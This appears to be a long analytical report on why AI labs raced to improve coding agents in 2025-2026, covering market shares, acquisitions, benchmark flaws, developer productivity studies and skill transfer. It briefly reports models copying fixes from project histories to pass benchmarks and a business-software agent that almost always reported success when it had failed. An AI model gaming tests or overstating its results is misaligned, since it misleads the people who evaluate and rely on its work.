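Nine months later, Google still considered itself behind, and its researchers thought Anthropic's coding tools were better than their own. The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* relays a report that DeepMind had formed a group to improve Gemini at long programming tasks, such as writing software from scratch. Its leader, Sebastian Borgeaud, had previously run the pre-training of Google's models.

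Google co-founder Sergey Brin wrote in an internal memo that the company must "turn our models into primary developers" of code. He required every engineer working on Gemini to use internal agents for complex tasks. He also told employees that better coding was a step towards AI that can improve itself, because a strong coding agent, combined with AI that could handle mathematics and experiments, might automate much of an AI researcher's job. Brin stated the research motive much more directly than Simo did in any reported remarks.

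Google was also relying more on models trained on its own internal code. It could not release these models to the public, but they could still help it build the next Gemini. Because Google could not sell them, they are unusually good evidence that it had a motive other than selling coding models. This does not prove that the motive was AI research, because Google employs many programmers and would also benefit a lot from faster work on Search or YouTube.

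Customers mattered to Google as well. In the same month, Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026) reported that Google's leaders were anxious because Anthropic and others were offering businesses better and more popular coding tools. The company was combining some of its separate coding projects to move faster and benefit from the surge in demand.

By June Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was saying publicly that the company was somewhat behind in agentic coding and long tasks, and presenting low prices as its advantage. Digital Today, a Korean technology site retelling a CNBC report, says developers who adopt a company's coding tool tend to use its models and cloud services too. That reason to compete in coding applies to Google and Microsoft more than to Anthropic. A coding tool that earned little could still bring in cloud customers,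 whose spending would not appear in estimates of coding revenue.

### Who gained and lost API customers

Menlo Ventures gives these shares of what companies spend on model APIs, for all uses and not just coding:

| Lab | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| All others | 12% | 5% |

Google's share fell by more than half, but its API revenue probably did not fall. Total API spending only had to grow 2.3 times (21 ÷ 9) for Google to earn as much as before, and all business spending on AI grew 5.4 times. Google was missing out on growth, which puts less pressure on a company than losing revenue.

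The table also conflicts with the a16z survey, in which Wang and colleagues put OpenAI's share of large companies' spending at about 56% in January 2026. Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic was already ahead in 2025. Each firm has invested in the company its research ranks first. The samples also differ, because a16z polled only large companies and Menlo Ventures estimated the whole market. Both found Anthropic gaining quickly, so the direction of change is more reliable than the exact shares.

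Google's position began to improve just after Menlo Ventures published its report. On 18 November, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a cheaper model for complex coding and analysis. The model ranked first on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents and third overall, according to 虎嗅网's *Gemini 4 Neon是好车，奈何Antigravity跑不起来* (2026). It cost a quarter less per token than Google planned to charge from December for its flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon. 虎嗅网 also collected complaints that agents in Antigravity could repeat themselves for hours over a simple change. In one code review test, Antigravity raised fewer false alarms than Claude Code and Codex but also found fewer of the faults.

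Developers who disliked Antigravity could use Neon elsewhere. 字母榜's *Claude用户投奔谷歌，反重力再烂都挡不住* (2026) reports data from T3 Code, an open-source coding tool that offers models from several labs. Between 11 November and 1 December, Google's share of model calls in T3 Code rose from 1% to 15%, Anthropic's fell from 75% to 61%, and OpenAI's stayed at about 20%. In the first 53 hours, 9% of the installations that had mainly used Opus 5.5 the week before tried Neon. Curiosity explains some of this, and T3 Code's users probably switch models more readily than banks do. Still, Google gained about as many percentage points among this small group in three weeks as it had lost over a year in Menlo Ventures' estimates.

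### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft had already been selling GitHub Copilot for years when Claude Code appeared. Copilot was still the leading coding product at the large companies that Wang and colleagues surveyed in January 2026. Sixty-five percent of those companies chose established vendors when they could, citing trust, easier purchasing and links to their existing systems.

Microsoft's weakness was that it sold access to other companies' models. In early June 2026, Digital Today reported that Microsoft was about to unveil its own coding model for Copilot, along with lower prices than its rivals and more usage-based billing. GMT Eight's *Microsoft and Google Race to Catch Up* (2026) attributed the urgency to newer products such as Claude Code and Cursor, which had taken much of the recent growth. Its own model would also let Microsoft keep money it would otherwise pay a supplier, so its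 motives appear mostly commercial.

Meta published SWE-RL, an early method for training models on real software projects, in February 2025. By April 2026 it was tracking how many tokens its employees used, according to The Decoder. These steps show interest in coding research and in getting staff to use AI, but not a decision to put coding ahead of Meta's other work.

### SpaceX buys Cursor

Musk's AI company xAI merged with SpaceX in February 2026. Two months later, SpaceX got the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for the companies' joint work. SpaceX said the two companies would build "the world's best coding and knowledge work AI", according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026). The Decoder's *Musk's SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to fix xAI's coding gap* notes that xAI had struggled to build good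 coding tools on its own, and that the $60 billion price was more than double Cursor's latest valuation.

SpaceX agreed to the full purchase on 16 June, paying entirely in its own shares (Quartz, 2026). Cursor's revenue was then about $2.6 billion a year, according to Techzine's *SpaceX acquires Cursor for $60 billion* (2026), so the price was about 23 times annual revenue, and SpaceX was evidently paying for more than Cursor's existing sales. The $10 billion alternative would have equalled almost four years of revenue.

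SpaceX wanted Cursor partly for its people. The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that xAI had lost dozens of engineers and data staff, and that Cursor would get access to SpaceX's large stock of chips in return. SpaceX also gained the record of developers' work used to build Grok 4.5.

### Chinese open-weight labs

Several Chinese labs release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run on their own computers and train further. These labs took up coding early. DeepSeek released its first public model, DeepSeek Coder, in November 2023, more than seven months before Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out. In July 2025 Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu released Kimi K2, Qwen3-Coder and GLM-4.5, all aimed largely at coding and agents.

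The best-documented reason is that code can be checked automatically, and DeepSeek, as described earlier, trusted automatic checks more than learned judges for long training. A lab with little reputation abroad can also prove itself on public coding benchmarks, since foreign developers can download its model and repeat the test.

Low prices matter more for agents than for chat. Open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens in 2026 and closed ones $0.70, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), an article on the Menlo Ventures report. At those prices, the 30-step coding task described earlier, which uses about 1.2 million tokens, would cost 15 cents with an open model and 83 cents with a closed one. A single chat question costs so little with either that few people would notice the difference.

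Chinese models accounted for 89% of what US businesses spent on open models:

| Model | Developer | Share of US business spending on open models |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi | Moonshot | 61% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 15% |
| GLM | Zhipu | 11% |
| Llama | Meta | 7% |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 3% |

The sums were small by the standards of Anthropic or OpenAI. Open models processed about 2,900 trillion tokens a month, which at $0.13 per million comes to roughly $4.5 billion a year. The labs that made them received only part of that, because customers can run open models on their own machines or pay a hosting company to do it. Coding revenue from the United States is therefore a weak explanation for the Chinese labs' priorities, although they may have earned more at home or hoped to sell other services to people who knew their models.

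Cursor shows why a US company would build on one of these models. It was paying Anthropic and OpenAI for every call while competing with Claude Code and Codex for the same programmers. To train a model on its own users' behaviour, it also needed weights it could change, which the labs did not provide for their best models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came with such weights, and Fireworks, a company that runs models for others, supplied the computing infrastructure that generated the model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

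Few companies have gone as far. According to 观察者网, only 10% of AI developers gave existing models further training in 2026, up from 6% a year earlier, and 91% of those relied on an outside partner. Cursor had more to gain than most because it made a very large number of model calls for one kind of work.

### What the differences suggest

| Company | Main commitment to coding | Position in coding at the time | Main reason given or reported |
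|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | November 2023: first model is for code | New company | Automatic checks (explained in 2025) |
| Google | July 2025: Windsurf deal; April 2026: dedicated team | Weak | Better coding agents, then AI that can improve itself |
| OpenAI | March 2026: cuts to other projects | Behind Anthropic | Win back developers and businesses |
| SpaceX | April to June 2026: Cursor deal | Weak | Catch up in coding |
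| Microsoft | June 2026: plan for its own model | Leading tool at large companies | Lower prices |

OpenAI is the clearest example of a company turning to coding for revenue. It named the customers it wanted to win back, shut down other products, and then offered free usage to attract those customers. It is also the clearest example of a company copying a rival, and the two motives are hard to separate here. Simo pointed to Anthropic's success with businesses, so OpenAI was following Anthropic's business more than its benchmark scores.

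Google and SpaceX both spent billions when they had little coding revenue to protect, which suggests that current revenue was not the only motive. Expected revenue could still explain much of the spending. Google's $2.4 billion, which looked expensive in 2025, was only a tenth of what the labs' coding agents were earning a year later. Brin's memo and the models that Google could not sell are harder to explain by expected revenue, and they make Google the strongest evidence that the hope of automating research was a motive. DeepSeek is the strongest evidence that automatic tests drew labs to code, since it chose code before there was much money in it and gave away the result.

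The decisions of 2026 should not count as independent evidence for any one explanation, because by then every company on the list could see how much Anthropic was earning, and several said they were reacting to it. The earlier commitments are more independent, since GitHub Copilot, AlphaCode and DeepSeek Coder all came before Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Companies with very different businesses were therefore already investing in coding. Anthropic's success seems to have changed how much they were willing to give up for coding.

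## Whether passing tests means writing useful software

OpenAI cancelled products and Google spent billions to catch up in coding, both betting that better models would do work people wanted. The training explanation depends on tests that reward changes programmers can use, and the revenue explanation depends on customers getting value for their money. If the tests mostly rewarded the wrong things, the labs spent two years competing for scores that didn't measure how useful their models were.

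### How a wrong change can pass and a right one fail

A test checks only the cases its author thought of. Suppose a program crashes when it opens an empty file, and the test for the repair opens one empty file. An agent could stop the crash by making the program skip every file smaller than a kilobyte. The test would pass, but users could no longer open their short files. Ye and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger sets of tests revealed errors in programs that had passed the original tests.

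Tests can also be too demanding. In one SWE-bench Verified problem, a user wanted a tool that draws diagrams of code to read type hints, which are notes about what kind of value a variable holds. The human programmer's fix included a new function named `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name. The problem description never mentions it, so a model that solved the problem but gave its function a different name would fail. In another problem, the human fix repaired three bugs and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

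The effect of such errors depends on how good the model is. Suppose a model makes 100 attempted fixes, of which 20 are right, and the tests accept every right fix and 10% of the wrong ones. They accept 20 right fixes and 8 wrong ones, so 20 ÷ 28, or about 71%, of the accepted fixes are right. If a share *p* of attempts is right and the tests accept a share *f* of the wrong ones:

**share of accepted fixes that are right = p ÷ (p + f × (1 − p))**

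| Right fixes per 100 attempts | Wrong fixes accepted | Share of accepted fixes that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 71% |
| 50 | 5 | 91% |
| 80 | 2 | 98% |

A fix that passes the tests is therefore more likely to be correct when it comes from a stronger model, if the tests still catch 90% of wrong fixes. They may catch fewer, because a stronger model's mistakes can be subtler, and training models to pass tests favours the mistakes that tests miss.

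If the same tests also rejected 10% of correct fixes, the weakest model in the table would score 26% and the strongest 74%. The benchmark would overstate the weakest model's ability and understate the strongest's, so scores could level off while models were still improving.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Scores on SWE-bench Verified had begun to level off by February 2026, with the record rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for abandoning the benchmark, which the company had helped create: many of the remaining problems had faulty tests, and models had seen some of the answers in training.

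The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and 59.4%, or about 82 problems, turned out to have serious faults:

- 35.5% had tests that required a particular implementation, as in the `get_annotation` example.
- 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description did not mention.
- 5.1% had other faults.

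These percentages apply only to problems that a strong model had already struggled with. OpenAI did not audit the other 362. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier judged the benchmark's error rate relatively low, which could be true of the whole set even if most of the problems that models still fail are suspect. If the 82 were impossible to solve without knowing the answer, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record.

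OpenAI first suspected that models already knew some answers when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible from their descriptions. One of them, from the web software project Django, required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not mention. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. The 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, so if memory explains even half of them, it added more to the model's score than the gap between the leading models at the time.

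OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some problems or their human fixes. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details as specific as the line numbers of the change. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points that exposure added to any model's score.

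OpenAI had a motive to retire a benchmark on which Anthropic held the record, but anyone can check the examples it published, because they come from a public set of problems.

### The short life of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, as a replacement. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes a public set of 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

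OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind that decision. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated them and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

No model could have scored 80.3% if 30% of the tasks had been impossible, but some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers considered weak tests the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, while the agent review found only 4.1%. Agents seem to be worse than people at noticing such tests, which also matters for training because systems such as CodeMidas rely on agents to remove bad tasks.

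Models could also pass tests by looking up the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports an experiment by Cursor in which 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful fixes came from the project's history or the web. When Cursor blocked access to both, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

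Looked-up fixes accounted for about 55 of the 87.1 points, or 63%, but the score fell by only 14 points, so the model could apparently solve about three quarters of those problems without help. Cursor's 87.1% was well above the 69.2% that PitchBook cited for the same model, so the lower, published score may have contained much less copying.

FrontierCode tries to measure quality more directly. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released it in June 2026. According to AI Beat (2026), more than 20 open-source maintainers (the people who decide what goes into a project) each spent over 40 hours writing tasks. They also wrote a scoring guide for each task with six criteria, including whether the change works and whether it breaks anything else. In November, the best model solved about half the tasks on a later version of the test. Cognition is not a neutral judge of coding agents because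 it sells them, but whether a maintainer would accept a change is a better measure of quality than whether the change passes the tests.

### Whether maintainers would accept the change

To test this, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified, to review 296 changes written by AI models. Five models, ranging from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written the changes for 95 of the benchmark's problems. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each change, and METR told them to overlook missing tests, which made the review easier for the models to pass.

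The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided each model's approval rate by this baseline, so it would report a 34% approval rate as 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The models' average approval rate was 24 percentage points below their average test score. Some rejected changes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem.

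The models in the study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. METR thought better instructions could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and the changes were small, with the human fixes averaging about 17 lines.

METR found little sign of tests that were too strict. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one of those problems. OpenAI's audit, which seems to conflict with this finding, deliberately examined problems that a strong model kept failing. Across ordinary problems, the more common error seems to have been accepting work that a maintainer would reject.

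The results may also help explain why developers liked Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than both. Yet the three models passed the tests for similar numbers of the 95 problems: 60 for Opus 4, 61 for GPT-5 and 63 for Sonnet 4.5. If the same was true in daily use, two models with nearly equal scores could have left programmers with quite different amounts of cleanup. Amodei similarly claimed that some models seemed good at code but not in the ways users cared about. METR tested only one OpenAI model, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

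### Trials with individual developers

A change that needs cleaning up can still save time. METR's 2025 trial measured how long programmers took with and without AI. In it, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks from large open-source projects they already worked on and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Most developers used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, two of the models that had built Anthropic's reputation in coding.

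The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but their tasks took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterward, they still believed it had saved them about 20% of their time. The sixteen developers knew their projects very well and do not represent all programmers, but the result showed how badly developers can misjudge their own speed. The best models at the time solved about half of SWE-bench Verified.

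METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the original developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero, and METR considered the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

Some developers refused to take part in METR's trial, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would save 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. AI would save 4 of the 20 hours, or 20%. If the developer leaves out the two tasks that benefit most, the trial would show a saving of only 5%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people. Participants who did other work while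 an agent was running found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data provided little evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimated a speed-up of about 20% in a reanalysis that deliberately favoured large effects. That figure is better read as a test of how much selection could matter than as a best estimate.

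By late 2026, METR was trying a design in which everyone used AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster. They were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, an older model released the same year. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But running time is easy to measure, and agents do unusually well when they can measure their own progress. The pilot also cannot show how either group would have done without AI.

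### What happened inside companies

Companies' own records cover far more people, though usually without random assignment. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites three randomized field experiments from before the era of agents. Among their 4,867 developers, those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. Less experienced developers gained the most, which may partly explain why METR's veterans did so badly.

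*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) is the most detailed study of agents at a single company. It followed Microsoft engineers who began using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in January 2026, and used the records of colleagues who never tried either tool to estimate how many pull requests the adopters would otherwise have merged. Adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was still about 20% in March and April, so novelty alone doesn't explain it. Nearly all of the engineers could already use Copilot in their editors, so the 24% is the extra benefit of agents over older AI tools.

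Engineers chose whether to adopt agents, so those whose work suited agents best may have adopted them first. Murphy-Hill and colleagues checked for this by repeating the analysis as if the rollout had happened the previous October, and found no effect. A merged pull request is better evidence of usefulness than a passed test, since someone at the company accepted it, but engineers with agents may have split their work into smaller pull requests.

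Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared the two tools among engineers who used only one of them. Copilot CLI users merged 25% more in weeks when they used it than in weeks when they did not, and Claude Code users merged 11% more. This comparison deserves more suspicion because the two tools went to different groups of employees, and because the researchers disclose that they work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

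In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared companies that adopted AI tools earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all, using data up to March 2026 on about 700,000 workers at 718 companies. Coding agents raised pull requests by 23%, almost the same as at Microsoft, and lines of code added by 30%.

But companies did not finish significantly more work. Chen and Stratton counted the tasks and whole projects that companies marked as complete, and their estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. The tasks do not seem to have become larger. Code review took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. This is consistent with METR's maintainer reviews, since someone has to find the changes that pass the tests but aren't good enough.

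Many of these companies had used agents for only a few months, and those that reorganise how they review code may do better. Still, the result is a reason not to count code, or even pull requests, as finished software.

### Why customers kept paying

Menlo Ventures estimates that business spending on coding rose seven- to eightfold in a year, yet one study found no clear increase in finished work. Much of this contrast can be explained by how cheap agents are compared with programmers. Claude Code typically costs $13 a day, about 2% of what a programmer's day costs at $75 an hour. A tool that made the programmer only 3% more productive would cover its cost, and neither METR's second trial nor Chen and Stratton's data can rule out a gain of that size.

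The heaviest users' spending is harder to justify. At $1,500 a month, or about $71 per working day, the agent has to raise a developer's output by about 12% to cover its cost. If reviewing its code took an extra half hour of a colleague's time each day, that would cost another $37.50, nearly three times the typical daily token bill.

Buyers can also misjudge how much AI helps them, as the developers in METR's first trial did. Their spending therefore shows that they expected a benefit, and repeated spending shows that they were not badly disappointed. Some developers turned down METR's $50 an hour rather than work without AI. Their refusal is somewhat better evidence because they gave up money, but people also pay to avoid tedious work that they could do just as quickly themselves.

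### How well scores tracked usefulness each year

In 2024, large differences in scores probably reflected real differences between models, but even the better models were of limited use as agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 of the 95 problems in METR's sample, and maintainers would have rejected many of those fixes. The 26% gain in the field experiments came from an assistant that suggested code to a person, which SWE-bench does not measure. Programmers' preference for Claude is better evidence than its score of how useful it was that year.

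The gap between passing tests and writing useful software was probably widest in 2025. The scores of Anthropic's models on SWE-bench Verified rose from 49% to 81% between October 2024 and November 2025, but they far overstated the share of real problems the models solved. Developers in METR's study were slower with AI in the first half of 2025, and about half of the passing changes from that year's models were not ready to merge. The rising scores still reflected some real improvement, because the share of changes that maintainers would accept also rose from the oldest models to the newest, though perhaps more slowly.

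By 2026 agents were more useful, but scores on the old benchmark no longer reflected this. They barely moved in the months when Microsoft's engineers were merging about a quarter more pull requests, and OpenAI recommended the benchmark's replacement for less than five months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

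Tests were therefore good enough for training models and for distinguishing one generation from the next, but not for showing which of two rival models was better when their scores differed by only one or two points, as they often did in launch announcements. To learn whether its model was more useful than a rival's, a lab had to ask maintainers or watch what customers did.

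## Whether coding skill carries over, and why mathematics did not take its place

If training on code made a lab's models better at everything else, the lab could tolerate flawed coding tests and would have reason to focus on coding even if programmers paid no more than other customers.

Coding skill may carry over to other tasks in two ways. An agent that can write and run code can operate other software, so it may be able to do office work without special preparation. Training on code may also improve a model's reasoning, even on tasks where it writes no code.

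### How a coding agent does office work

Early agents could use only the tools that a developer had prepared for them. A bank's agent might have had tools for reading a balance and for withdrawing, depositing and transferring money, but none for finding which customers' balances had fallen three months in a row. To answer that question, a coding agent can write a database query, run it, read the error message if it fails and try again. Since most office work takes place in spreadsheets, databases and business applications, such an agent could in principle do much of it.

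*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) tested this on a fictional company's copy of Odoo, business software for managing sales, stock and staff. The agent had a command line, a database login and short examples of five kinds of record. In one task, two customers wanted 40 and 30 office chairs within set budgets and deadlines. The agent had to decide what to take from stock and what to manufacture, keep a profit margin of at least 25% and spend as little as possible on parts. A script then compared the database with the correct result.

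With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent scored above 80% on ten easy tasks, such as creating an order or choosing the cheapest supplier. Its performance broke down on tasks with at least five decisions and five constraints. When the rules allowed only American suppliers, it looked for names containing words such as "American" or "Northern", although the database recorded each supplier's country. It almost always reported success, even when it had failed.

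In the test by Ivanov and colleagues, coding skill let the agent use the business software Odoo but did not make it follow the company's rules. They blame uneven feedback. Broken code produces an error message, but Odoo accepts an order from the wrong supplier without one. They suspect that training on code teaches models to treat a script that runs as a finished job, though they did not test this. Both models they used dated from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

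### Training on code, testing on something else

*What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea that code teaches reasoning. The team trained models from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens of text, and trained comparison models with the pure code (programs without comments or explanations) replaced by more of everything else. Including pure code greatly improved programming but lowered results on mathematics benchmarks by 14.38% overall, mainly because of worse results on hard problems.

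Earlier studies had found that training on code helped reasoning, and one recommended that code make up about a quarter of the training text. Zhao and colleagues think those gains came from documents that mix code with explanation, and they kept such documents in both versions. Their experiment also held the total amount of text fixed, so it measured the combined effect of adding code and removing other text. A lab with enough text and computing power might avoid some of the loss.

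Reinforcement learning comes later in training and can have different effects. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on 12,000 programming problems. One was a base model, and the other had already learned to follow instructions. These are their scores, in percent, before and after the training:

| Test | Base model | Instruction-following model |
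|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 56.4 → 50.8 | 69.0 → 72.0 |
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 10.0 → 6.7 | 13.3 → 16.7 |
| CountDown (arithmetic puzzle) | 1.1 → 0.0 | 24.4 → 22.6 |
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzle) | 17.9 → 13.9 | 10.1 → 17.6 |
| Zebra (logic puzzle) | 0.3 → 31.2 | 31.5 → 32.1 |

The instruction-following model improved on four of the five tests, but most of the gains were small. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so each question is worth about 3.3 points. The base model got worse on four tests, partly because it gave answers in a format the grading software could not read. Its large gain on the Zebra puzzles probably also had more to do with format than with logic.

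The same problem affects SWE-RL, Meta's experiment with reinforcement learning on software issues alone. Wei and colleagues reported that the model improved on five other kinds of test, while a version trained to imitate worked examples got worse. But three of the five were also about code, and on the mathematics test only the reinforcement-learning version reliably gave its answers in the required form.

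Gains also depend on the subject being tested. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) compared six kinds of task and found that models improved considerably at mathematics, code and science when trained on other subjects, but improved little at logic, simulation and work with tables unless trained on those tasks directly. Training on code alone may therefore do little to improve a model's work with spreadsheets.

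A more recent experiment had better results with spreadsheets. In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on command-line tasks, including many in which it had to recover from its own failed attempts. Its score rose by 13.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, 11.0 points on a spreadsheet benchmark and 20.0 points on AIME 2025, or about six of 30 questions. However, the first stage of training used about 6,000 examples of recovery written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger model, so some of the improvement may have come from copying that model's general habits. The tasks also included a lot of ordinary file handling, so the model was not trained on programming alone.

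### Office work can improve coding too

In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested transfer in the opposite direction, from office work to coding. They trained a 122-billion-parameter model on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, none of which was software engineering. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

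That is a net gain of about 42 problems out of 731. The trained model solved 77 problems that the original had failed, so it must also have failed about 35 that the original had solved. That split is too lopsided to be explained by which problems happened to be in the benchmark, but all the results come from a single training run, and another run might have produced a different gain.

The trained model worked more carefully than the original. It ran tests in 73.3% of its attempts, up from 37.5%, and spent less time rereading material. Its changes added an average of 112 lines instead of 416. In one problem, both models had to reorganise part of a chat program. The original checked that the new functions existed but left other files calling the old ones. The trained model searched for those calls, updated them and ran a check.

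Ritchie and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells training data to labs and benefits if office tasks prove valuable. They first trained their model to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by Kimi K2.6, so some of its useful behavior came from a stronger model, as with ReTerm. They also did not train a comparison model on the same amount of software work, which might have raised the coding score much more.

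Still, if the skills that carry over are checking results and keeping track of a long task, coding is only one way to teach them. Its advantage is that practice tasks take less work to make. People had to write the office tasks and a grading script for each, whereas CodeMidas produced its coding tasks automatically. The benefit to other skills therefore gives labs an extra reason to train on code, but that reason depends largely on how little work automatic tests require.

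### How benchmark scores move together

If coding skill carried over completely, the best coding model would also be the best at everything else. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined how closely scores on different benchmarks are related. It used principal component analysis, which looks for a weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the difference between models as possible. One such sum accounted for about half of that difference. It gave every benchmark a positive weight, which means that models that did well on one tended to do well on the others. The main benchmarks had similar weights, such as 0.30 for graduate-level science questions and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified.

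A second, much smaller pattern was only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to tests of operating a computer or working in a simulated company, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that fitted it best were all from Anthropic, led by the October and June 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-5 fitted it least.

Epoch AI offers two interpretations of the general pattern. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each skill needs separate work, and scores rise together because labs work on all of them at once. The second pattern slightly favours the contingent view, since Anthropic concentrated on agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. SWE-bench Verified is not among the benchmarks with the largest weights in that pattern, so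 Claude stood out more for carrying out tasks on a computer than for coding as such.

Model rankings also provide weak evidence that coding skill carries over to other fields. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models, using a scale on which 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank in coding therefore predicts its rank in another field almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

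Much of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Any leading model of 2026 would beat any model of 2022 at both law and programming, whether or not one skill helped the other. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) also found strong correlations across 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but the models date from 2019 to 2025, so the same caution applies. Comparing models released at about the same time is more informative. In autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index while trailing Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

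### Claude Cowork

Anthropic's own products show more directly how far coding agents could extend beyond programming. Claude Cowork, released as a research preview in January 2026, can read files, move between applications and carry out office tasks without showing the user any code. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Codex and Anthropic’s Claude spark coding revolution* that Boris Cherny's team built it in about a week and a half, mostly using Claude Code.

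Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that adoption of Cowork had "outpaced" that of Claude Code at the same point after release, as Rijo reported. The statement includes no user numbers, and the comparison favors Cowork because Anthropic had far fewer existing customers who might try a new product when it launched Claude Code.

The potential market outside engineering is also much larger. Anthropic's chief commercial officer, Paul Smith, estimated that engineers make up 2% to 5% of staff at the average large company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Predicts Demand for Cowork Agent to Dwarf Claude Code* (2026). Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, including 500 engineers. If each engineer used $270 of Claude Code a month, the typical figure estimated earlier, the company would spend $135,000 a month on them. If the other 9,500 employees each used $70 of Claude a month, just under the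 ceiling that Anthropic reported for users without Claude Code, it would spend another $665,000. Few companies are close to having every employee use an agent, but the potential revenue shows why a lab would want to offer a coding agent to other office workers.

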